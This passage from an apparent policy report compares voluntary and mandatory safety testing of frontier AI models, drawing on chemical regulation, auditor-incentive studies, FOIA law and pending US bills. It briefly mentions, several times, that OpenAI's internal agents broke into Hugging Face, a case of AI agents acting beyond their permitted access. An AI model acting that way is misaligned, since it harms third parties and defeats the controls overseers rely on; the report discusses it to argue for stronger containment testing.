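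The finding about explicit threats is compatible with the p × C model's prediction, which is about how much a company will agree to do. The model assumes that the company then does it. But a company that signs under threat may mostly want the threat to go away, whereas one that signs without a threat may have wanted to improve anyway. Short and Toffel interpret their results in terms of companies' own motivation to comply, though it is hard to tell whether threats weaken that motivation or regulators threaten the companies that have the least of it.

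These facilities also had legal duties under the Clean Air Act, and regulators could penalise them for breaking the law regardless of what they had promised. The study is therefore better evidence for combining voluntary commitments with enforceable duties than for relying on commitments alone.

### AI before and after the 2026 election

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 did not require AI developers to get a license, so they had little reason to think that refusing a test would lead his administration to impose a mandate. The order probably lowered the chance of that happening, or at least confirmed that it was low.

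On a simple reading of the model, developers should then have volunteered very little, but several were already giving CAISI their models, and OpenAI submitted Astra for review under the June framework. They may have had commercial reasons. C may also be very large for a leading developer, because a mandate could delay a release. If a delay would cost $500 million in lost revenue, the developer would be willing to spend up to $10 million on voluntary testing even if p were only 0.02. A large C might also explain why companies that signed the Joint Commitment endorsed audits but didn't promise to hold back a model that did badly, since that promise could cost them as much as the mandate would.

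The elections of 3 November 2026 probably made regulation more likely. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Some of them may have cared much more about data centres than about dangerous models, since voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres.

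Safety rules have some support in both parties. The FRONTIER Act, a pending bill that would require independent audits, has 11 bipartisan co-sponsors, and more than two dozen House members have joined a new cross-party caucus on AI safety. But Lau and colleagues relay a report that one of the bill's Democratic backers may advance a revised version without its Republican author, who hasn't agreed to her changes. Some incoming committee leaders also oppose a special House panel on AI because they want to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

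Trump can still veto a bill. If every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Suppose the election doubled the chance that Congress passes a testing law, from 0.3 to 0.6, but Trump would accept only one such bill in five and Congress could never override him. The chance of a federal law would rise from 0.06 to 0.12. An agency run by his appointees would then have to enforce the law.

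The states may matter more in the short term. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. A developer that sells its model nationally could have to test it if one large state passed a law requiring tests. If five states each had an independent 10 per cent chance of passing such a law, the chance of at least one law would be about 41 per cent. The real chances aren't independent, because states copy each other and Congress could override them all.

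The Joint Commitment's signatories agreed to their deadlines a month after the election. The model predicts this if p had risen, but the timing is weak evidence because the signatories may have planned to add deadlines anyway. If they did act because they feared the new Congress, Short and Toffel's results suggest they will be less likely to follow through unless somebody checks.

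## How a duty to test can begin without a finding

Legislators can require tests without making a regulator prove a risk first. They can make the duty depend on how much of a product a company makes, how much computing power it used, or whether it plans to release the product. They can also have the regulator justify each test by showing something easier to establish than a risk. The European Union, China and several American states already have such laws. Members of Congress had proposed several more for AI by December 2026, but none had passed.

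### Tonnage in the European Union

The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, came into force in 2007. A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply safety data. The required data increase with the company's annual tonnage:

| Tonnes a year | Examples of the data added at this level |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Skin irritation, mutations in bacteria, short-term toxicity to water fleas |
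| 10 to 100 | A 28-day toxicity study, a screening test for effects on reproduction |
| 100 to 1,000 | A 90-day toxicity study, effects on development before birth |
| 1,000 or more | Effects on development in a second species, more detailed reproductive studies |

Under REACH, officials don't have to show that the substance may be harmful or that it reaches anyone. A company can leave out a test for a good reason, such as that results for a similar chemical already answer the question, but the company has to make that case. With EHA, EPA had to justify requiring the tests. The two plants that made EHA produced at least 9,000 tonnes a year together, so at least one of them would have been in REACH's top band, and officials would not have had to argue about whether gloves prevented exposure.

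The weakness of REACH is the quality of the data companies submit. The agency has three weeks to check that a registration is complete, and a company that hears nothing can go ahead. This check doesn't establish that the studies are sound. The agency examines only a share of registrations in depth (at least 5 per cent in each tonnage band at first, and 20 per cent since 2020), and it has often found important data missing. A company can challenge the agency's decisions before its Board of Appeal and then in the EU's courts.

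### A stated need in the United States

When Congress amended TSCA in 2016, it kept the original grounds for requiring tests and added one that is easier to meet. EPA can now require new information when it needs it for particular purposes, such as evaluating the risk of an existing chemical or reviewing a new one. It can do so by order, which is quicker than a rule because EPA doesn't have to propose the order and take public comments. EPA must publish a statement explaining why it needs the information.

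The Vinyl Institute's lawsuit shows how much EPA still has to justify. In March 2022 EPA ordered tests of whether long-term exposure to 1,1,2-trichloroethane, an industrial chemical, harms birds. The institute, a trade association, sued that May, and the D.C. Circuit struck down the order in July 2024. Bergeson and Hutton, in *Court Vacates TSCA Section 4 Test Order*, go through the six matters that the court examined:

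| What EPA had to justify | Result |
|---|---|
| Why it needed new data | EPA lost, because it hadn't explained why it couldn't estimate the effects on birds from studies of mammals |
| Why the tests had to use vertebrates | EPA lost, because it gave its reasons only in its brief and the non-public record |
| Why it skipped simpler screening tests | EPA lost, because the record didn't show that it had properly assessed the available information |
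| Why it used an order and not a rule or consent agreement | EPA won |
| Whether birds were exposed to harmful amounts | EPA won, because it didn't have to show this |
| Whether it had considered costs and laboratory capacity | EPA lost, for lack of evidence in the record |

EPA's win on exposure is the most important change from the old law. In 1988, EPA needed a more-than-theoretical basis for suspecting both exposure and toxicity, but in this case it was enough that EPA needed the bird data to complete its risk evaluation.

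But EPA still had no valid order 28 months after issuing one. Some of its failures look fixable, since it could have published explanations it had already written. The court also refused to let the institute add scientific information it should have submitted earlier, which discourages companies from saving their evidence for court. Still, EPA has to build a defensible record for each order, whereas the European agency can rely on a tonnage figure.

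### Computing power in the EU's AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument.

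The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using evidence such as benchmark results and the number of users. Such a designation is close to a finding of risk, but the Commission needs to make one only for models below the threshold.

Developers of these models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. They must also reduce the systemic risks they find and report serious incidents. They don't need the Commission's approval before release, so they can sell the model if the Commission does nothing, though they remain liable for inadequate tests.

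The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Developers that sign it agree to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model and, with some exceptions, to use independent evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Meta still has to do the evaluations for any model the Act covers, and show by other means that they are adequate. CAISI's agreements, by contrast, have no such duty behind them.

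The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, order a developer to withdraw a model, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €600 million, compared with California's $1 million per violation. For models that were already on the market in August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

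Four months is too little time to judge enforcement, but there are reasons to doubt it will be effective. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) discusses the view of Anton Leicht, an AI policy writer, that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. Of the 20 jurisdictions studied, none of which had a frontier developer of its own, only the EU had imposed a binding duty on developers to evaluate models. Only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions across the sample were binding law.

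European rules may also affect models sold elsewhere, because a developer usually trains one model for every market, even if it writes fuller documents for Europe alone. Tests on that model could therefore help users everywhere, as long as the developer acts on the results outside Europe too.

### Public release in China

In China, the duty to test begins when a company plans to offer a service to the public. Since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice this covers most public chatbots, and companies wait for regulators to accept the filing before they launch.

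Unlike the American and European laws, the technical standard for the assessment gives companies a clear pass mark. A developer must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample. It must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer.

China's tests mostly cover what a model says, including political content, discrimination and privacy. A model could pass them and still be good at breaking into computers. The rules also exclude systems that companies don't offer to the public in China, so they wouldn't have covered an internal evaluation like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

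### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53. Developers above both thresholds must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

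The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's. A developer therefore has to run a particular test only if its own framework promises it, as in California.

### The laws compared

| Law | Trigger | Who tests | Deadline | If the state is late | Appeal |
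|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REACH | A tonne a year | The company | Three weeks for the agency's completeness check | The company can go ahead | Board of Appeal, then EU courts |
| TSCA orders since 2016 | EPA's stated need | The companies named in the order | Set in each order | An existing chemical stays on sale | Federal appeals court |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations, or designation | The developer, often with outside evaluators under the code | Two weeks to notify the Commission | The developer can release, since it needs no approval | EU courts |
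| China's filing rules | Public service that could influence opinion | The company or an assessor it hires | Before launch | In practice, the company waits | Administrative review or a lawsuit under general law |
| RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The developer, under its own framework | Framework published in advance; incidents within 72 hours | The developer can release, since it needs no approval | Defence in court if the attorney general sues |

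### What a compute threshold gets wrong

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a regulator can check it before anyone tests the model. But computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data, times the number of parameters the model uses for each token. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported 14.8 trillion tokens and 37 billion parameters per token for its V3 model in 2024, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from the same year, used about 15.6 trillion tokens and 405 billion parameters, which gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

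DeepSeek reported that V3 did better than Llama on most benchmarks. The European threshold therefore covers the weaker model but not the stronger one, and the American threshold covers neither. This is a problem even if neither model is dangerous, because the same thing could happen with dangerous models.

Developers can also make a small model more capable by training it on a larger model's answers or giving it more computing power when it runs. The laws generally cover general-purpose models, so a specialised model, such as one trained only on genetic sequences, could also fall outside them however much compute its developer used.

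Large models can also be harmless. A developer might spend a lot of compute on a model that performs poorly, or keep selling an old one that newer models have far surpassed. As chips get cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover more of these harmless models, while better training methods will let developers build dangerous models with less compute. Raising the threshold would exempt more of the harmless models but also more of the dangerous ones, and lowering it would do the reverse.

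The EU deals with this fairly well, because developers can argue for an exception and the Commission can designate smaller models. The Commission can also raise or lower the threshold.

Legislators could instead define the trigger by capability, as Senator Mark Warner has proposed. His bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) covers a model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, public health or safety. This trigger is closer to what legislators care about, but nobody can apply it without testing the model, so it brings back some of the circularity of TSCA. A developer that hasn't tested for a dangerous capability could honestly say that it didn't know the law applied.

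A two-stage system would probably work better. Every model above a low compute threshold would get a cheap screening test, and only those with worrying scores would need the full set of tests. REACH also starts with cheaper tests, but it adds more based on tonnage rather than results.

### The bills in Congress

The bills differ most in whether the government tests a model itself and whether it can stop the release.

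#### Review by the NSA or the Energy Department

Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, the bill would have the Commerce Department write rules for "covered foundation models". Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, and information about its training and tests, before releasing it or deploying it after a substantial change. The NSA would look for capabilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

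The review would take 30 days, and the government could extend it only once, by another 30, according to New Jersey 101.5. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. The bill is much stronger than a duty to test, because the NSA could recommend changes that keep a model off the market for some time. But if the NSA missed the deadline, the developer could release the model.

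Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act would give the NSA less time. Developers would have to register frontier models and hand over their weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). A company that failed to do so would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. PolicyRisk mentions a test facility at the NSA but no power to block a model that does poorly in testing, so the 21 days look more like a warning period than an approval process.

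A bill from Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, would have the Department of Energy test the most powerful AI systems. The department would set up a testing programme within 90 days of the bill becoming law, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Under the text on Congress.wiki, developers would pay at least $1 million a day if they deployed a system without providing what the programme requires, such as details of a model's training and architecture.

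#### The Senate negotiations

In September, Republican senators John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, the chairman of the Commerce Committee, were negotiating a broader bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court.

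Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the senators were considering letting the commerce secretary ask for proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. That request could trigger testing, much as EPA's statement of need does for chemicals. But the senators had published no text and disagreed about who should run the tests. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

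#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July with the Democrat Lori Trahan, requires regular checks without a finding and keeps a finding for emergencies. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer's duties grow with its size:

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on each new model by the time of release; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
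| Large frontier developer | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year to check this |
| Very large frontier developer | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed private organisation, with a report at least every six months |

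The assessors would judge whether the developer followed its own framework and whether its safeguards are adequate. They would also cover models that the developer uses only internally. A new under secretary of commerce could demand an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident or a major change to a model. The under secretary would have to consider the assessment necessary, but wouldn't have to find that the model was dangerous.

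Oddly, a company that spent $20 billion on AI but had no revenue would escape the bill's duties for large developers, which apply only to companies that meet both a spending and a revenue threshold. The under secretary could raise the bill's thresholds but never lower them. This makes little sense, because the bill also requires the under secretary to set them where they best separate dangerous models from harmless ones, and better training methods might call for a lower compute threshold.

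To suspend or restrict a model, the commerce secretary would need to find that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", and give reasons in writing. In an urgent case the secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment. It would last up to 45 days, and the developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. Until the final order was issued, it could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds.

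## Who runs the tests, what they can see and who can delay a release

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to hire an auditor every year, as Illinois will from 2028. But an auditor may soften its report to keep the client, see too little to find a problem, or find one and have no way to make the company act. Required and voluntary testing both have these weaknesses, and contracts can fix some better than others.

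### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court began requiring plants with a high potential to pollute to submit an outside auditor's report every year. The plants chose and paid their own auditors. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. Despite these protections, the scheme worked badly. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

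Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. Their experiment lasted two years and covered 473 plants, about half of which they randomly put under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
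- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal limit. The new rules cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80 per cent. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings typically vary), mostly because the dirtiest plants polluted less. In a later summary, Duflo and colleagues write that auditors under the old rules reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when 59 per cent did. Gujarat adopted the reforms in January 2015.

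Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more accurately under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors joining. The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. They think the changes depend on each other. For example, repeat readings would do less good if an auditor still needed a reputation for leniency to win its next client.

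The trial compared two kinds of required audit, so it doesn't show that voluntary audits are worse. It does show that a legal duty to hire an auditor can produce very unreliable reports. The plants had a strong reason to respond to honest audits, because the regulator could cut off their water and electricity, and had done so to almost 10 per cent of plants in the year before the study. If nobody can act on an AI audit, better incentives for the auditor might produce more honest reports without making any model safer.

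AI tests are also harder to check than pollution readings. Two competent teams can get different results from the same model because one had better tools or spent longer testing. Another team could still repeat a sample of the tests under the same conditions, which would at least catch invented results.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contract terms stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between developers and auditors. It also calls for a body that can discipline auditors, and for urgent work on making auditors less dependent on their clients for income. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in more auditing as well as experience of it.

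Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, suggests rotating auditors and having someone other than the developer select them. Gujarat's three-year limit suggests that rotation does little if the company still chooses the replacement. Khan also points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so the government could assess them all itself without waiting for a private auditing industry to grow. Developers would then no longer pay their auditors. But the government would have to recruit from those same developers, and its staff might hope to return to them.

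### The Industrial Bio-Test fraud

Auditors can also invent their results, as Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), an Illinois company, did in the 1970s. IBT ran more than a third of the toxicology tests done in private American laboratories. GAO's *Pesticide Safety* (2014) reports that federal investigators found untrained staff, poor records and fabricated data, including data on rats that IBT had already reported dead. EPA found 801 of IBT's tests invalid, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *EPA sets a deadline for pesticide makers* (1983). EPA had already approved some pesticides using false data, and many of them needed lengthy retesting.

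In October 1983 a federal court convicted three former senior IBT employees of mail fraud and lying to the government (EPA, 1983). One had worked for Monsanto, IBT's largest customer, before running IBT's rat studies, and he returned to Monsanto afterwards. Cooling-off periods are meant to restrict such moves between a laboratory and its customers, but they would not have stopped anyone at IBT from making up numbers.

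Pesticide makers had to supply safety data to get approval, so requiring tests didn't prevent the fraud. The FDA responded in 1978 with rules on good laboratory practice, and the EPA followed in 1983. The EPA applies such rules to pesticide studies and to tests under TSCA's test rules and consent agreements. The rules require laboratories to write study plans, maintain and calibrate their equipment, check the quality of their work and keep records. An inspector can then compare a laboratory's report with what its staff did. But a laboratory can follow every rule and still run a study that misses the most important hazard.

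The rules also depend on inspections, and EPA did few of them. GAO found that between 2009 and 2013 EPA inspected 51 to 80 of about 1,400 eligible laboratories a year. At that rate the average laboratory would be inspected roughly once every 18 to 27 years, whereas the FDA aimed to inspect its laboratories about every two years. By 2013 EPA had four inspectors. Most inspections also came after EPA had approved the pesticide. Officials told GAO that they hadn't refused or revoked an approval because of an inspection in the previous five years, though they had sometimes made a company repeat a study.

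Similar rules for AI could require testers to write a plan before they start, record the exact version of the model and the tools they used, and keep a record of every attempt, including failed ones. Developers could accept all this by contract. They could also pay into a common fund and let someone else assign their auditors. With so few developers, this would be fairly easy to set up, but any developer that disliked its auditor could leave. A statute is necessary to make a developer keep an auditor it doesn't want, and to bar a dishonest auditor from the whole market.

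The law against false statements to the government generally covers volunteered information too, so a voluntary programme that reports to CAISI would have some protection against fraud. The law usually would not apply to a private auditor that reports only to the developer.

### What different kinds of access reveal

An honest tester can still miss a danger if it sees too little. Charnock and colleagues write that outside testers have mostly worked through an API, an interface that lets them send requests to a model and read its answers. Testers can learn more from a version with fewer safeguards, from the company's records or by working inside the company:

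| Access | What testers can learn | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Interface to the release version | What users can get from the model, and how easily they can get past its safeguards | Abilities that the safeguards hide |
| Version with safeguards removed | Something closer to the most the model can do | Whether the safeguards would hold after release |
| Internal records | Which tests the company ran, what it found and how it decided to release | Anything that staff didn't write down or the company withheld |
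| Work inside the company | Whether monitoring and security controls work in practice | Systems outside the agreed scope, and changes after the testers leave |

The Hugging Face break-in shows why the last of these matters. Testers using an interface might have found that OpenAI's agents were good at hacking, but they couldn't have found out whether OpenAI's own systems would contain them. The risk came from a capable model combined with weak controls. CAISI's tests of models with reduced safeguards examine the models' abilities but not those controls.

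Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, which differ partly in how much an auditor has to trust what the company says. The lowest matches the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. The next adds more access to private information and an assessment of the whole company, and they suggest it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible. Even a very good audit would therefore depend somewhat on the developer's honesty, and a statute wouldn't change that until the methods improve.

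Charnock and colleagues propose that when an evaluator working inside a company asks for more than employee-level access, the company may refuse only if it has a specific reason and explains it to the evaluator. This seems a good rule, because the evaluator could then report what it asked for and didn't get. Charnock and colleagues also note that working on site can be more secure, since the company doesn't have to send sensitive material outside and can limit what evaluators take away.

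Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the model or the software around it. They want each audit to list the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and to expire when those conditions change. For instance, an audit of an agent that can't reach the internet should expire when the developer gives the agent internet access.

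Contracts can meet the access condition fairly well. Anthropic and OpenAI have already given evaluators access when no law required it, and evaluators may learn more from willing staff than from staff who answer only what the law demands. But a developer may narrow that access once the questions become awkward, much as companies left the children's chemical programme when EPA might have asked for more data. Charnock and colleagues cite nuclear power, banking and meat production, where federal rules provide for on-site inspection. A statute could similarly give AI inspectors a right to enter and see certain records, and leave the developer and evaluators to agree on deeper access.

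### Secrecy for volunteered information

Anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), including information that companies have given the agency. Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential business information. For many years, agencies could more easily withhold information that companies had volunteered than information the government had required.

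The leading case concerned the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry body whose record King and Lenox contrasted with that of Responsible Care. The institute voluntarily gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission safety reports on condition that the commission keep them confidential, and a campaign group asked for copies. The full D.C. Circuit agreed in 1991 to rehear the case, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, and ruled for the commission in 1992. It held that an agency could withhold volunteered information if the company that supplied it wouldn't normally release it to the public.

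For required information, the court kept a stricter test from 1974. To withhold it, the agency had to show that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get necessary information in future. The distinction made sense because companies might stop volunteering reports if an agency published them, but would still have to hand over what the law required.

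The Supreme Court removed most of this difference in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a newspaper's request for data on food-stamp spending at individual shops. The Court rejected the competitive-harm test, overturning more than forty years of precedent, according to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*. Under the new standard, quoted in Mondaq's *Department of Justice Issues New Guidance on Exemption 4*, information is confidential at least where it is "both customarily and actually treated as private by its owner" and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The Court didn't decide whether the assurance is required, and CM Trade Law's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* reports that several later courts have said it isn't.

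Required information therefore now gets much the same protection that the 1992 ruling gave volunteered information. If a developer has always kept its safety tests private, an agency could probably withhold them whether it got them by agreement or under a mandate. Scores from CAISI's own tests are less clearly protected, since Exemption 4 covers information an agency obtains from someone else. The NSA could use a separate exemption for classified information.

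A testing mandate alone would therefore not make results public. Congress would have to require publication, as it largely did for health and safety studies under TSCA. FOIA also doesn't apply to a private auditor's files, so the public would see an auditor's report only if a contract or another law required the auditor or developer to publish it.

A developer may show testers less if it expects them to publish everything, but outsiders can't tell a thorough test from a poor one if the testers publish nothing. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board, and sometimes to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. Charnock and colleagues would let the developer remove sensitive details but not findings that merely look bad. The evaluator would keep control of the text and say whether the removed details affect the conclusions.

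Under a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026, the developer would decide what to remove to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information. In her analysis of the framework, Khan identifies this as the weak point of such schemes, because she thinks these categories could cover almost anything. She says a regulator should hold an unredacted copy and somebody else should settle disputes. This is a good compromise, but the public would have to trust a regulator that may depend on developers for expertise.

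A contract can guarantee publication of test results if the developer agrees before seeing them. If the developer and evaluator decide afterwards, the public will mostly see the good results. A statute is better for setting a minimum that every developer must publish, because otherwise a missing report could mean a bad result, an unfinished test or no test at all. A statute could also protect an evaluator that warns the government about a serious danger despite a confidentiality clause.

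### Who can delay a release

Suppose an independent tester with good access finds that a model is dangerous and says so. Under most current arrangements, the developer can still release it:

| Arrangement | Who can delay a release | If the developer goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements with CAISI or UK AISI | The developer | No legal penalty for ignoring advice |
| Framework under the June 2026 order | The developer | No legal penalty |
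| Joint Commitment | The company's managers or board | Criticism, and perhaps a deception case |
| Laws in California, New York and Illinois | The developer, under its own framework | Possible penalties if it broke its framework |
| EU AI Act | The developer, though the Commission can order it to withdraw a model | Possible fines |
| American AI Security Act (proposed) | The NSA, for up to 60 days and until the developer carries out most recommendations | A breach of the law, unless the NSA missed its deadline |
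| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | The commerce secretary, usually after finding an imminent catastrophic risk | A breach of the law |

Advice is the weakest of these powers, but testers can give it quickly and without the evidence they would need in court. NIST says that CAISI's agreements support "voluntary product improvements". Advice may be enough when a developer didn't know about a fault and would want to fix it, but is unlikely to be enough when the developer would lose its lead over a competitor by fixing it and most of the danger falls on other people.

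A contract could go further and bar the developer from releasing a model until the evaluator had finished or the developer had fixed any serious problem. But to enforce this, the evaluator would have to sue the company that pays it or gives it access, and the two could agree to drop the clause at any time. Damages would probably be small, because the evaluator itself loses little if a dangerous model is released, and courts tend not to enforce contractual penalties far above the likely loss. A judge might order the developer to wait, but only if the evaluator got to court before the release.

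Customers have more leverage. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments include audits in their purchasing requirements, especially for uses such as health and defence. A government doesn't need a finding of risk to refuse to buy an unaudited model, but its refusal can't stop the developer from selling that model to others.

A company's board can stop a release without any new law. OpenAI said in 2024 that its Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Charnock and colleagues say that committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust should be told about serious problems their companies haven't resolved. They also want each company to make a senior employee responsible for responding to the evaluators, and to publish its plans for acting on the evaluators' recommendations.

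A company's board can act overnight on evidence too weak to survive a court challenge. But its directors may hear about a problem only from the managers who want to launch the model, so evaluators need to be able to contact the board directly. Directors also have to weigh the company's interests, and the company may be able to replace them or change their powers. The companies that signed the Joint Commitment didn't promise their board committees a veto over releases.

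Only a statute can reliably stop a developer that wants to release a model. OpenAI's proposal would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, once CAISI had the staff and expertise, but CAISI could only recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that this requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. Anthropic proposed a stronger system eight days later, modelled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of models that fail their tests.

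Letting CAISI extend its deadline could reduce the number of models released before their evaluations are complete. Suppose CAISI has two teams, each of which needs 30 days to evaluate a model, and five developers submit models on the same day. If developers can release after 30 days, three models are released without a completed evaluation. If CAISI can extend the deadline once by another 30 days, as the NSA could under the American AI Security Act, the teams finish four evaluations and only one model is released without one. Khan suggests either a limited extension of this kind or enough funding for CAISI to keep up with submissions. She notes that a draft House bill implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, and warns that limited funding for expert staff and classified computing would make the deadline harder to meet.

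A short hold while testers finish their work shouldn't require a finding of risk, because its purpose is to learn whether there is a risk. A longer hold should require written reasons that a court can review, since it could cost the developer a great deal and give officials power over a company they dislike. Neither hold would cover a model that the developer uses only internally, as OpenAI was using its agents when they broke into Hugging Face. To cover internal use, the law would have to let officials suspend it, and they would need to know about it in time.

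## What evidence would show that a voluntary programme is adequate

To judge whether a voluntary programme is adequate, outsiders would need to know roughly what share of dangerous models it stops. A good test report can show only that one model is unlikely to be dangerous in the ways the testers checked. Even if the tests are good, a dangerous model can reach the public if its developer never submits it or if nobody acts on a bad result.

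### What a report on one model should contain

AI developers usually publish their safety tests in system cards or model reports. These documents had no widely used standard in 2025, so *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed one. It has 28 criteria for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities, and 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies commented on it. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. The points measure only how clear the report is, so a report could get full marks even if the test was bad or the model was dangerous.

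Most of the criteria would also suit tests of other dangers. At a minimum, readers need to know:

- which threat the test concerns, including who might misuse the model and what help they would need from it;
- what score counts as a pass, and whether the testers chose it before they saw the results;
- which version of the model they tested, and how it differs from the one on sale;
- how they tried to draw out the most the model can do (elicitation);
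- how many independent trials they ran;
- how well human experts do on the same test;
- what went wrong, including failures by the model, faults in the test and evidence against the developer's conclusion.

Listing the threats also lets readers see which ones are missing. When Stelling and colleagues scored companies' safety frameworks, most companies got close to zero for committing to look for risks outside usual categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

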